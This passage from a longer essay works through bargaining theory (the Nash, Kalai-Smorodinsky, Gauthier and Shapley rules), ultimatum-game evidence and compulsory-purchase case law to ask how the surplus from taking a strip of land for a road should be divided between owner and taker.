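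If an extra dollar is always worth the same to each party, the first two conditions are enough to set the price of the road. The owner and the builder can divide the $60,000 however they like, so for any split, they could also swap shares. They must therefore gain equally, and since they waste nothing, each gains $30,000.

The other two conditions deal with lopsided cases. We can choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No other agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a product above 1, the largest possible. All possible agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose solution is a gain of 1 each. By the third condition, that is still the solution when we remove the extra agreements.

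In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Under the rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't mean Bill did better. Doubling all of Jack's utilities wouldn't change the solution, so the rule doesn't depend on comparing one man's gain with the other's.

Critics have mostly attacked the third condition. Suppose a law caps the price of any permission at $80,000. Under Nash's rule, the price of the road stays at $70,000, because the parties weren't going to agree on more than $80,000 anyway. But the owner can now hope for at most $40,000 of the surplus, while the builder can still hope for all $60,000, and some people will think this should affect the price.

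Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, dropped the third condition and derived a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most he or she could have gained without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Without the cap, each could have gained at most $60,000, so each gets half of that and the price is again $70,000. With the cap, each gets 60 per cent of his or her maximum, which is $24,000 for the owner and $36,000 for the builder, at a price of $64,000.

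Their replacement for the third condition applies when one party's prospects improve. Suppose the most that either party could hope for stays the same, but whatever the builder demands for himself, more is left for the owner than before. Then the owner should do better, or at least no worse.

The economist Ken Binmore doubts this, pointing out in *Social Contract II* (1988) that it is false in some of the most natural models of how people bargain. He knows of one game in which rational players would arrive at Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, but the players must first bid probabilities against each other, and a referee then runs a lottery. Binmore asks who organized this game and what makes anyone obey its rules.

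Gauthier's rule for dividing rent, which he calls minimax relative concession, gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's when there are two parties. Each party first claims as much as possible, so the owner claims a price of $100,000 and the builder a price of $40,000. A party's relative concession is the amount the party gives up, divided by the difference between the claim and the disagreement point. At a price of p thousand dollars, the owner's concession is (100 − p)/60 and the builder's is (p − 40)/60.

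Gauthier's rule makes the larger concession as small as possible. At $80,000, the owner concedes a third and the builder concedes two-thirds. At $70,000, both concede half, and at any other price one of them would concede more than half.

Gauthier's reason is that equally rational people can't expect each other to make concessions they wouldn't make themselves. Binmore replies that Gauthier uses "concession" in two senses. If it means the fraction, then everyone wants his own to be small, because that means more money for him. But it doesn't follow that rational people must regard equal fractions as equal sacrifices.

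Even if the rule is right, Hardin (1988) notes in *Bargaining for Justice* that it applies only to what people gain by cooperating, beyond what they could have produced separately. We can use it to divide the $60,000, but not to decide whether the field was the owner's in the first place.

### What moves the price?

If both parties value every dollar equally and nothing limits the price, all three rules give each party what he or she would have at the disagreement point and split the remaining gain equally. So how much each party receives depends heavily on where that point is.

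If the law lets the builder cross for $40,000, he already has the whole surplus at the disagreement point, so all three rules set compensation at $40,000. The rules, like the lost sale, can show that $40,000 is too little only if the owner is allowed to refuse.

An offer from somebody else might also change the starting point for dividing the gains. Suppose again that a pipeline company will pay $65,000 for the same strip. If the owner would sell to the company if talks with the builder failed, she starts $25,000 ahead. That leaves $35,000 to divide, and adding half of it to the company's offer makes the price $82,500.

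Binmore thinks this way of using an outside offer is usually a mistake. He distinguishes what people have after walking away for good from what they have while they are still arguing, for example during a strike. In his model, the bargain starts from what they have while they argue. The outside offer matters only if it is better than what the owner would have got without it. She still has her field during the talks and the builder still has no road, so the price stays at $70,000. If the pipeline company offered $80,000, the builder would have to pay that much, but no more.

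Threats can move the disagreement point too. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to cover them. Suppose the builder can commit himself to opening a rubbish tip next to the field if the talks fail. The tip would cost the owner $20,000 and the builder $4,000. An agreement would save them that $24,000 on top of the $60,000 surplus, so they have $84,000 to divide. The owner starts at minus $20,000 and gains half of the $84,000, so she ends up $22,000 ahead and the price falls to $62,000. The threat saves the builder $8,000 even though he never opens the tip.

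Gauthier's proviso rules out starting from threats like this one, or from whatever would happen if everyone pursued their own interests without cooperating. Binmore worries instead that announcing a threat doesn't make it believable. If carrying it out would cost the builder $4,000 and gain him nothing, the owner may ignore it.

The split also depends on how patient each side is. Binmore describes a game devised by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people take turns making offers and both lose by waiting. When the gap between offers is very short, the outcome is close to a weighted version of Nash's solution that gives more weight to the more patient person. If the builder discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and the owner at 5 per cent, she gets two-thirds of the surplus and the price is $80,000. If she is the less patient one, perhaps because she is behind on her mortgage,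 and the rates are reversed, the price is $60,000.

So far, each party has valued every extra dollar equally, however much they have already gained. But the owner may be cautious. Suppose she would accept a certain gain of $15,000 in place of an even chance of $60,000. One measure of utility that fits this choice is the square root of her gain, because the square root of 15 is half the square root of 60. If the builder is still indifferent to risk, Nash's rule maximizes √g × (60 − g), where g is her gain in thousands of dollars. The maximum is at g = 20, so the price is $60,000. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, it would be about $62,900.

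| Situation | Price under Nash's rule | Price under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The original case | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| The law caps the price at $80,000 | $70,000 | $64,000 |
| The owner is cautious, as above | $60,000 | about $62,900 |
| The builder can bind himself to open the tip | $62,000 | $62,000 |

A cautious owner would plausibly settle for less, since she has more to fear if the talks fail. But her caution is a much less plausible reason why a builder who never asked her should owe her $10,000 less.

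### More than one owner

Another American mathematician, Lloyd Shapley, proposed a rule in 1953 that works for any number of people. Imagine the parties arriving one by one, in a random order. Each receives the amount by which his or her arrival increases what the people present can achieve together. A person's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible order. In symbols, it is

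φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

where n is the number of people, B is the group that arrives before person i, v is the surplus that a group can produce on its own, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

This approach pays each person their average contribution across every order in which people could sign up, so the actual order doesn't affect anyone's share. With one owner and one builder, whoever signs up second adds the whole $60,000. Each is second in half of the possible orders, so each gets $30,000 and the price is again $70,000.

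Now suppose there are two owners, either plot will do, and the surplus is still $60,000 after the builder has paid the minimum price for whichever plot he uses. The three people can arrive in six possible orders. A given owner adds $60,000 in one of them, when the builder arrives first, she arrives second and the other owner arrives last. She adds nothing in the other five, so her share is a sixth of $60,000, or $10,000. The other owner also gets $10,000, which leaves $40,000 for the builder.

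If he needs both plots, there is no gain until all three are present. The last to arrive adds $60,000, and each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets $20,000.

If two owners are interchangeable, competition leaves them with less. If one asks for $50,000, the other can ask for $49,000 and still get $9,000 more than her minimum. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $40,000 and neither gets anything above her minimum.

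| Who owns the land | Each owner's gain | Builder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Two owners, either plot will do (Shapley value) | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Two owners, either plot will do (competition) | $0 | $60,000 |
| Two owners, the builder needs both plots (Shapley value) | $20,000 | $20,000 |

With more owners, the Shapley value moves towards the competitive result. If any one of nine plots would do, each owner gets about $667 and the builder gets $54,000.

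When the builder could use either plot, the Shapley value awards $10,000 to the owner whose land he never touches, which is odd for a measure of compensation. Her plot helps him by weakening the other owner's bargaining position, but he hasn't crossed her boundary, so it is hard to see what he would be compensating her for.

The shares also depend on how we count the parties. If the sole owner puts half of her strip in her brother's name, and the builder needs both halves, the family's share rises from $30,000 to $40,000, although the land and the road are the same. Two interchangeable owners who agree to bargain as one raise their joint share from $20,000 to $30,000. A court that used the Shapley value would have to decide whether to count people, plots or title deeds, and the rule doesn't specify which.

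### Does a bargain measure what is fair?

Most of these results reflect what each party can do to the other. The owner gets more when she can wait, and less when she is frightened or has a neighbour with a similar field. These facts help predict a price, but few seem relevant to what the builder owes her.

Nash described his solution as representing the agreements that both parties would accept as "fair bargains", and other writers have treated it as a scheme for arbitrators. Binmore rejects this use because he argues that ethical decisions require us to compare one person's gains with another's, and Nash's conditions exclude such comparisons. He accepts that the solution has no merit as an ethical concept and says that the only question is whether it predicts correctly.

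Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, also supports reading these rules as measures of how much it is worth to someone to take part in a bargain, rather than as verdicts about fairness. That worth depends on the person's attitude to the uncertainty of dealing with other players. For people who are neutral about that uncertainty, it is given by the Shapley value where the parties can make side payments, and by the Nash solution where they can't. On this reading, taking part in the bargain is worth $30,000 to the owner, but whether she deserves to take part is a separate question.

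Still, there is an argument for dividing the $60,000 equally that doesn't depend on bargaining power. Neither the builder nor the owner has shown a better claim to the whole, and if nothing relevant distinguishes them, it is reasonable to treat them alike. But this argument weakens if they differ in a relevant way. If the builder is rich and the owner is poor, the same sum adds more to the owner's well-being, and one might think that she should have more than half.

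Nozick complained that we lack an acceptable theory of the just price. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule appeared one year after that complaint and Gauthier's appeared twelve years after it, but they haven't removed the grounds for his doubt. Each of the rules now available rests on at least one condition that supporters of another reject, and the same rule gives different prices depending on where we think the parties start.

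But his doubt is about the exact figure. None of these rules gives the builder the whole surplus when only one field is suitable and its owner is free to refuse. They do only if he could have had it without her agreement, or if a competing owner would have sold at the same minimum price. In the case of competition, $40,000 is also what she would have received in an ordinary market, so full compensation and market compensation are the same. Someone can therefore be unsure whether the fair price is $60,000 or $80,000 and still be confident that it isn't $40,000.

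### How people divide money

Evidence about what people agree on when they bargain can help us estimate market compensation. Most of this evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can only accept or reject the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything.

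If both players care only about money, the second should accept any positive amount, so the first should offer as little as possible. Similarly, if a builder could make one final offer and the owner believed it was final, the builder would offer her a dollar more than $40,000.

The players in the first experiment, who divided 4 or 10 German marks, didn't behave like this. According to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 per cent of the money, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered half. When they played again a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent, only two offered half, and responders turned down 5 of the 21 offers.

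Twenty-one pairs is a very small sample, but later experiments found similar results. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 per cent, and responders rejected about 16 per cent of offers. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent and reject most offers below 20 per cent. Given these rejection rates, proposers make the most money by offering between 40 and 50 per cent.

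If the builder offered 40 per cent of the surplus, the owner would get $24,000 and the price would be $64,000. If the owner made the offer and kept 60 per cent, the price would be $76,000. These figures are only illustrations, since real negotiations over land rarely end after one offer. Both are well above full compensation.

People might be less generous with $60,000 than with 10 marks. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered a smaller share when there was more to divide, but a later meta-analysis, *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), found almost no effect on ultimatum offers. The stakes in most experiments, though, are far below the price of a field.

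Culture seems to affect how much proposers offer, though researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *Social preferences across different populations* describes an early comparison in which proposers offered most in the United States and Yugoslavia and least in Israel. In every country, they offered more than pure self-interest would predict. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported substantial differences among 15 societies. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences in what proposers offered, but they grouped countries by continent, which could hide differences between neighbouring countries.

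*Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020), the largest recent test, draws on about 20,000 observations from 2,000 classroom experiments in several countries. Responders accepted equal splits more often, and more quickly, than slightly unequal ones. When the students traded in markets with many buyers and sellers, prices soon settled close to the point where supply meets demand. So people who lean towards equal shares when they face one other person don't impose them on a market. This fits the contrast between an owner with the only suitable field and an owner with rivals.

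The experiments are better evidence of what the builder would have paid than of what he ought to pay. A proposer may offer 40 per cent because he thinks it fair or because he fears the other player will reject less, and Güth and Kocher mention both motives. The second motive applies to the builder only if the owner can refuse, and a builder who has already crossed need not fear her refusal.

The money in these games also came from the experimenter and belonged to neither player beforehand. Güth and Kocher suggest that this is why half is the most common offer. When researchers instead auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, and they typically offered about a third of the money. In other research, proposers who earned the role by doing better in a quiz also offered less.

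That would help the builder, who believes he has earned his gains. But the finding about earned roles may not be reliable. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three failed attempts to reproduce it, with more than 1,250 participants in all. In any case, doing well in a quiz is not much like owning a field, and no player in these games took anything from the other.

### Gains that people may keep

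A telephone survey suggests that people don't always expect gains to be shared. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler called randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked whether various business decisions were acceptable or unfair.

Kahneman and colleagues asked people about a small factory that sells tables for $200 each. When the cost of making a table fell by $40 and the factory cut its price by $20, 79 per cent of 102 respondents found this acceptable. Another 100 people were told that the cost had fallen by $20 and the price had not changed, and 53 per cent found that acceptable. The researchers conclude that a firm has no "unequivocal duty to share its gains" with its customers, although it may not increase its profit by making them worse off than they were on the usual terms.

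The builder could cite this to argue that $40,000 leaves the owner no worse off and that he himself is only keeping a gain. But the factory saved money because its materials became cheaper, and it took nothing from its customers, whereas the builder saved money by using the owner's land. A respondent who let the factory keep its $20 might well object if it had saved the money by taking a neighbour's timber without asking and paying him the least he would have accepted.

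The answers to another survey question are more of a problem for the owner. A landlord learns that his tenant has taken a job close to the house. Expecting the tenant to want to stay, he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Of 157 respondents, 91 per cent called this unfair. An owner who asks for $70,000 because the builder has no other good route is also charging more because one person depends on her.

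Unlike the tenant, who could compare the new rent with the old one, the builder had no earlier price for crossing the field. Kahneman and colleagues also think people are more willing to let a seller take the highest offer for goods that are easy to resell or that store value, such as houses and paintings. Land seems to belong in this group, although a right to cross one particular field would be hard to resell.

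Kahneman and colleagues use "fair" to mean only that a substantial majority of the people they studied would call something fair. They don't claim that these opinions are correct. They also observe that people judge a price by what is normal, and that terms which seem unfair at first may come to seem fair as people get used to them. If builders had spent a generation bulldozing fields and paying each owner $40,000, most people surveyed might well think $40,000 was fair, but an owner could still ask why the builders had always kept the rest.

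## Do states that take property pay for the gain?

Governments have long been in much the same position as those builders. They take land without the owner's consent for roads, schools and reservoirs, and they usually pay market value, which is $25,000 for the strip of field. The government, or whoever it gives the land to, keeps any gain from the project. Some legal systems pay owners more, but most of those only add a percentage to the market price. Very few increase the payment when the taker gains more.

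### What has the owner lost?

The best-known American statement of the rule comes from a dispute over a triangle of land in Boston. The city laid out a public street over 2,955 square feet belonging to the Chamber of Commerce. A neighbouring dock company had rights of way, light and air over the land. All sides agreed that the payment should be $60,000 if the court ignored these rights when valuing the land, and $5,000 if it took them into account.

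The Chamber, the dock company and a bank with a mortgage on the plot jointly claimed the $60,000. Between them they held every interest in the land, so they thought the city should pay for the whole of it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the claim, writing that the question is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained". A public street did the dock company no harm, and the Chamber had lost only a plot subject to someone else's rights, so Holmes thought the larger sum would pay for a loss that nobody had suffered.

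Later judges turned this remark into a general rule. In 1913 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule against an owner of riverside land who wanted payment for the river's potential water power. The syllabus of the Court's *Roberts v. New York City* (1935) repeats the rule. In that case, the city took a railway spur and paid for the structure as scrap.

But the owners in Boston asked for the price of an unencumbered plot, which none of them had, rather than a share of what the city would gain from its street, so Holmes was not deciding who should get a surplus. He also distinguished their claim from a more modest one, that the jury should consider how much the chance of the dock company giving up its rights added to the market value. An owner who says she lost a chance to bargain is claiming a loss too, and we can't tell from Holmes's remark about gains whether she is right.

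### Value that the project creates

English law reaches a similar result by valuing the land as if the taker's project didn't exist. Nicholls (2004), in *Waters and others v. Welsh Development Agency*, traced this rule through a century and a half of cases. He was a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

In an ordinary sale, an owner can profit from a buyer's special need. Nicholls gives the example of a house worth £750 as a house but £1,000 to the nursing home next door, so its market value is £1,000. Compulsory purchase law, however, excludes from compensation any value that comes only from the taker's own plans. In an 1870 case about old graveyards in the City of London, the owner could not claim the extra value the land would have as a site for buildings and a new street. Nicholls explains that Parliament cannot have intended to raise the price of land by giving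 someone the power to take it for a purpose.

The rule is usually named after Pointe Gourde, a limestone quarry in Trinidad. In 1941 Britain agreed to lease land on the island to the United States for a naval base, and the Crown took the quarry to supply the construction. According to a case summary of *Pointe Gourde Quarrying and Transport Co Ltd v Sub-Intendant of Crown Lands*, the owner argued that the base had made the limestone more valuable. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, ruled in 1947 that compensation could not include an increase "entirely due to the scheme underlying the acquisition". Parliament has since made this rule statutory as the "no-scheme principle".

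English law counts some value that only the taker would pay for. In 1939 the Privy Council considered land beside a malarial harbour in India. The land had a spring of clean water, and the harbour authority was the only possible buyer for the water. The judges held that the owner should get the price a willing authority would have paid in a friendly negotiation. In a 1955 case, the government took the freehold of a property where it was already the tenant. A freehold is usually worth more to the sitting tenant than to anyone else, and the Court of Appeal made the government pay a price that reflected this. Nicholls thought any other result would have been very unfair, since the landlord could have charged any other tenant the same.

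When the state takes property in England, the owner can sometimes receive part of a surplus that depends on one particular buyer, provided the surplus would have existed without the state's project. This is close to Nozick's market compensation.

In *Waters* it would not have. A barrage across Cardiff Bay was going to flood mudflats that were an important habitat for birds, so the government had to create a replacement reserve. It took 225 acres of farmland from the claimants, who put forward three values:

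| Basis | Per acre | For 225 acres |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | £4,500 | about £1.0 million |
| Nature reserve | £13,000 | about £2.9 million |
| Land that the barrage project could not do without | £28,000 | £6.3 million |

Nobody disputed that the owners could have the higher of the first two figures. The third would have given them part of what the barrage was worth to its promoters. The Lands Tribunal, the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords all refused it, because the owners' bargaining power came only from the barrage.

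A tribunal would treat the builder's road the same way if a public authority built it. The authority would pay $100,000 for this route because it plans a road there, so the tribunal would ignore that figure and ask what the strip would sell for if nobody had planned one.

The rule can be unfair between neighbours as well as between owner and taker. Suppose two fields are worth £10,000 each, and a new station will raise the value of nearby fields to £60,000 each. The railway takes one field and pays £10,000, while the owner of the other sells to a developer for £60,000. Nicholls recognised that this problem has no easy solution. If tribunals define the project widely, owners who lose their land do much worse than those who keep it, but if they define it narrowly, the authority has to pay prices that its own spending has raised. He thought Parliament should decide how to balance these interests.

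Taxing the neighbour whose land wasn't taken would remove the disparity without paying more to the owner whose land was. So the comparison between them doesn't by itself show that someone who loses her land should share in the gain. It does show that ignoring the project's effects when setting compensation doesn't keep all of the gain for the public, because some of it goes to neighbours who contributed nothing beyond owning land the project didn't need.

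### Who owns the hope of planning permission?

In England, a farmer's land may be worth £10,000 an acre for growing wheat, but a developer who expects to get permission to build houses might pay £150,000. The £140,000 difference is called hope value. Whoever takes the land must ordinarily pay it, as Sales and Hamblen explained in the UK Supreme Court in 2023 in *Secretary of State for Transport v Curzon Park Ltd and others*. Compensation also covers the value of any permission the land already has.

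Other buyers would also pay hope value, so losing it is an ordinary loss, like losing the pipeline company's offer for the strip of field, even though hope value can look like a share of the taker's gain.

Since the *Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023*, some public bodies can avoid paying for the chance that land will get planning permission. When they take land under listed powers for housing and development, the health service or education, they may ask for a direction requiring valuers to assume that nobody would get this permission. Valuers still count any permission already granted. The body must state what it will do with the land, and under most of the housing and development powers this must include a certain number of affordable homes. The authority confirming the purchase may approve the direction only if it is justified in the public interest.

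An owner can recover the missing hope value if the confirming authority finds that the body has not done what it said it would, and that either ten years have passed or the body has no realistic prospect of doing it within that time. The authority must also conclude that nobody would have approved the direction for what the body did instead. The owner then receives the difference between what she was paid and what she would have been paid under the ordinary rule. She has no claim to anything more, even if the body has made ten times that amount from the land.

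The *Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025* extended the scheme to land taken on behalf of parish and community councils. It also removed a bar on public bodies confirming their own purchase orders when those orders contain one of these directions. Both changes were in force in England by 18 February 2026. Jessel's *CPO reform* reports that ministers intended councils to decide for themselves only where nobody objects. The government had asked about removing hope value from affordable housing sites without ministerial approval. Of the 160 people and organisations that answered, 38 per cent (61) were in favour and 40 per cent were against.

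The best argument for these directions is the view, which Hobhouse endorsed, that the community creates a site's value, here by deciding where people may build. If so, the farmer never had a claim to the £140,000, and paying her £10,000 takes nothing that was hers. But this argument applies equally to a farmer who sells to a developer voluntarily, and English law lets her keep the money, apart from tax. It is hard to see why a farmer's entitlement should depend on whether the buyer forced her to sell.

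The argument also supports giving the money to the public, but the public doesn't always receive it. In Inside Housing's *Hope value caps could be subject to legal challenges after CPO changes*, the planning lawyer Colette McCormack pointed out that most major regeneration projects involve private developers. Value taken from a landowner could therefore subsidise a developer's profit. Ian Fletcher of the British Property Federation said he would prefer landowners to invest their land in a project in return for a long-term share of its value.

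### Premiums on the owner's loss

Many laws entitle owners to more than market value, regardless of the taker's gain. English tribunals used to add a customary allowance to the price of the land. After a committee reported that compensation was often excessive, Parliament abolished the allowance in 1919. Smaller additions have since returned. Under the 2025 Act, an owner in England can receive 2.5 per cent of the value of her interest, up to £25,000. An owner who also occupies the land can receive a further 7.5 per cent, or an amount based on its area or buildings if that is greater, up to £75,000. At the percentage rates, the owner of the strip would get an extra $2,500.

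Some American states require compensation above market value. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment, and many states changed their laws in response. Michigan's constitution now requires at least 125 per cent of market value when the government takes someone's main home. Missouri pays 125 per cent for a home and 150 per cent for property that has belonged to one family for fifty years or more.

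India's land acquisition Act of 2013 adds a solatium, a payment for the distress of losing land against one's will, equal to the rest of the compensation. In rural areas the state first multiplies the market value by a factor of up to two, so the total can reach four times the market value. Under this formula, the owner of the strip of field would receive between $50,000 and $100,000.

Premiums of this kind respond to what market value leaves out, especially the owner's attachment to the place. *Eminent Domain and the Psychology of Property Rights* (2008), by Janice Nadler and Shari Diamond, reports two experiments prompted by public anger over *Kelo*. Whether a taking seemed just depended much more on people's attachment to the property than on the purpose of the taking. That fits Missouri's extra payment for old family property better than it fits the legal debate after *Kelo*, which was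 mostly about whether private redevelopment counts as a public use.

Their finding gives less support to paying owners a share of the gain. The minimum price that a family would accept for a house it has lived in for a century is far above market value. Paying the family that minimum would answer the complaint about attachment, even if the taker kept the whole surplus.

Since a premium only estimates the owner's loss, it can be wrong in either direction. At Michigan's rate, the owner of the strip would get $31,250, which is $8,750 less than her minimum. India's lowest figure would give her $10,000 more than her minimum, so she would receive part of the surplus, but only by accident. She would get the same $50,000 if the road were worth ten times as much to the taker:

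| Rule | Payment if the road is worth $100,000 to the taker | Payment if it is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 125 per cent of market value | $31,250 | $31,250 |
| Market value plus a 100 per cent solatium | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Minimum price plus a third of the surplus | $60,000 | $360,000 |

A premium can also prevent a worthwhile project. If the road is worth only $45,000 to the taker, a price of $50,000 will stop it, although the owner would have accepted $40,000. A correctly measured share of the $5,000 surplus can't stop the project, because the taker keeps the rest.

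### Payments that depend on the gain

English tribunals divide gains when they value land that controls access to other land. In the leading case, *Stokes v Cambridge* (1961), the city was taking land that would have been valuable for development but could only be reached across other land. The Lands Tribunal reasoned that a developer would have had to pay for access, at a price of about a third of the increase in value that access made possible. If a plot is worth £10,000 without access and £70,000 with it, whoever controls the access gets £20,000.

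In *Stokes*, the city owned the access land, so the tribunal deducted a third of the plot's development value from what the city had to pay for taking it. The tribunal was estimating what the parties would have agreed on, as Nozick's market compensation requires, and this time the estimate favoured the taker.

*Stokes* and *Waters* both involve land that somebody else needs, but the need in *Stokes* didn't depend on the taker's project. Any developer would have wanted a way in, whereas the reserve in *Waters* was needed only because of the barrage. An owner can therefore claim a share of the gain if the land is essential to many possible projects, but not if it is essential to one public project.

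Section 102 of India's Act is more direct. If someone sells acquired land at a profit within five years without developing it, 40 per cent of the increase in value goes to the people who lost the land, or to their heirs. Suppose the state takes a field for $50,000 and sells it undeveloped three years later for $150,000. The former owner gets $40,000 of the $100,000 increase.

This rule applies to the middleman Nozick complained about, like the collector who seized the violin only to pass it on. But it covers only the first sale, and not a taker who builds something. Since large gains usually come from building, most owners will receive nothing under section 102.

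The strongest ruling on sharing benefits concerns the Saramaka, descendants of Africans who escaped from slavery in Suriname and settled in the rainforest. Suriname had granted logging and mining concessions in their territory. The American Convention on Human Rights requires just compensation when a state deprives someone of property. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that this compensation includes a reasonable share in the benefits of any project that restricts the Saramaka's use of their land and resources. The state must also consult them and arrange an independent study of the project's effects. It needs their consent for large projects that would have a major impact on their territory.

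Holmes's remark treated the owner's loss and the taker's gain as alternatives, but the Inter-American Court treats a share of the gain as part of compensation. The Court did not say how large the share should be. When Suriname asked for clarification, the Court answered in 2008 that the state may not decide alone who should benefit and must consult the Saramaka. For past logging, the Court ordered payment based on an estimate of the harm, not a share of the loggers' profits.

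Other decisions have followed this approach. The Inter-American Court applied the same safeguards in 2015, in a case about mining on the lands of the Kaliña and Lokono peoples. In 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights published a decision on the Endorois, whom Kenya had removed from land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. It recommended that Kenya return the land and pay the Endorois royalties from economic activity there. In 2022, the African Court ordered Kenya to arrange talks between the Ogiek, a forest people, and those who hold leases or concessions on their ancestral land. The leaseholders may stay if they and the Ogiek agree on terms such as rent, royalties or a share of the benefits. If they can't agree, Kenya must compensate the leaseholders and return the land.

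The *Saramaka* judgment left open what percentage of the gains a state must share. The African Court's Ogiek ruling solves this problem by giving the Ogiek enough power to negotiate a percentage, so the court didn't have to choose one.

All these cases involve indigenous or tribal peoples, and the courts relied on the special connection between such a people and its territory. This connection may not explain the right to benefits. If losing a forest threatens a people's survival, their loss is very large, perhaps too large for money to repair, and there is good reason to require their consent. But these points concern their loss rather than the gain from taking the forest. The argument for sharing benefits seems to be that the timber and minerals come from their property, and a farmer whose strip of land saves a builder $100,000 can make a similar argument.

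### The case against holdouts

American legal scholars have mostly debated the surplus in cases where the state takes land for private development. In *The Economics of Public Use* (1986), Thomas Merrill pointed out that compensation at market value leaves the taker with the whole gain, as Nozick had said of full compensation.

Merrill worried partly that this encourages people to lobby for takings. If a city can take the strip for $25,000 and hand it to a builder who values it at $100,000, the city's help is worth $75,000 to him. He would spend up to that much lobbying for it, and so might a rival. If he had to pay the owner $70,000, the city's help would be worth only $30,000. The extra payment would discourage lobbying equally well if it went to the treasury, so this argument for paying owners more doesn't depend on whether they deserve the money.

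The usual defence of paying less is that owners would otherwise hold out. Suppose a road must cross ten fields, each owner would accept $40,000, and the road is worth $1 million to the builder. The surplus is $600,000. Because the builder needs every field, any owner can block the road, and each has a reason to sign last. If each demands $100,000 above the minimum, the demands exceed the surplus by $400,000 and the road isn't built. Even if each of ten independent negotiations has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only about 35 per cent.

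This is a strong argument against letting each owner refuse, but it has little bearing on the price. A law could take away the power to hold out and still award each owner $30,000 of the surplus. No owner could then delay the road by demanding more, and the builder would keep $300,000. Preventing holdouts doesn't justify paying only market value unless, as Lee claims, the owners have no right to the surplus. As Fennell noted, paying less is harder to justify when a private company gets the land.

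James Krier and Christopher Serkin build on that difference in *Public Ruses* (2004), suggesting that compensation should depend on how public the use is. Market value may be enough for an ordinary road or school, but when the government transfers land to a private developer, the owners should get more, and their payment could reflect the developer's gain. This would be difficult to apply because many projects, such as a stadium or a housing estate with some affordable homes, both serve the public and make a private profit. Courts would have to decide how public each project is before setting the compensation.

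Amnon Lehavi and Amir Licht's *Eminent Domain, Inc.* (2007) proposes a way to share the gain without asking a court to estimate it. The government would take all the plots needed for a large private development and transfer them to a company set up for the purpose. Each owner could choose either market value in cash or shares in the company in proportion to her land's value. The company would then sell the assembled land to a developer. If ten owners lose plots worth $25,000 each, all choose shares, and a developer pays $700,000 for the combined site, each owner receives $70,000, less costs.

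The sale price replaces a judge's guess about how much the land is worth to the developer. Competition between developers should push it towards the most that any of them would pay. Owners who don't want the risk can take the cash, and nobody can block the project. But if only one developer is interested, he may get the site cheaply. The proposal also doesn't compensate owners for their attachment to their homes, since an owner who would not have sold for $90,000 still loses hers for $70,000. And it works only when there is something to sell, which rules out public roads and flood barriers, whose benefits go to thousands of people in saved time and dry basements.

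For those projects, any share of the gain has to be based on an official estimate, and the taker's costs before taking the land are a further complication. Suppose an authority spends $35,000 on surveys and plans before it takes the strip. If it keeps the whole $60,000 surplus, it gains $25,000 overall. If it has to give the owner half, it loses $5,000, and an authority that foresees this won't plan the road. Deducting the planning costs first would leave $25,000 to divide, or $12,500 each. But the authority would then have a reason to exaggerate those costs, and somebody would have to check them.

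## What do courts award for use without permission?

A private builder who bulldozes the field without permission is a trespasser, because he has no legal power to do so. A court can make him pay the owner's loss, the price a reasonable person would have paid for permission, or his own gain. Suppose crossing the field earns him $100,000 before he pays the owner anything, and the two would have split the surplus equally if he had asked.

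| What the court measures | Payment | Owner's gain | Builder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's loss | $40,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| A fee for permission | $70,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The builder's profit | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

If every owner sues and wins, a builder does better by not asking when the award is $40,000, gains nothing by it when the award is $70,000, and does worse when the award is $100,000. If only half of owners sue and win, even the $100,000 award costs him $50,000 on average, which is less than the price of permission.

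Lawyers call an award of the builder's profit "gain-based" because it depends on what he gained, not on what the owner lost. Such an award isn't always best for her. If nobody uses the road and the builder makes no profit, she needs an award for her loss instead.

### The price of a borrowed horse

The leading English decision on fees for permission is the UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018). Lord Reed begins his judgment with older cases in which someone used another person's property without harming it. In 1914 Lord Shaw gave the example of someone who takes an idle horse from a man who hires out horses, without asking, then returns it and says it is "the better for the exercise". Lord Shaw thought the rider still owed the price of a hire.

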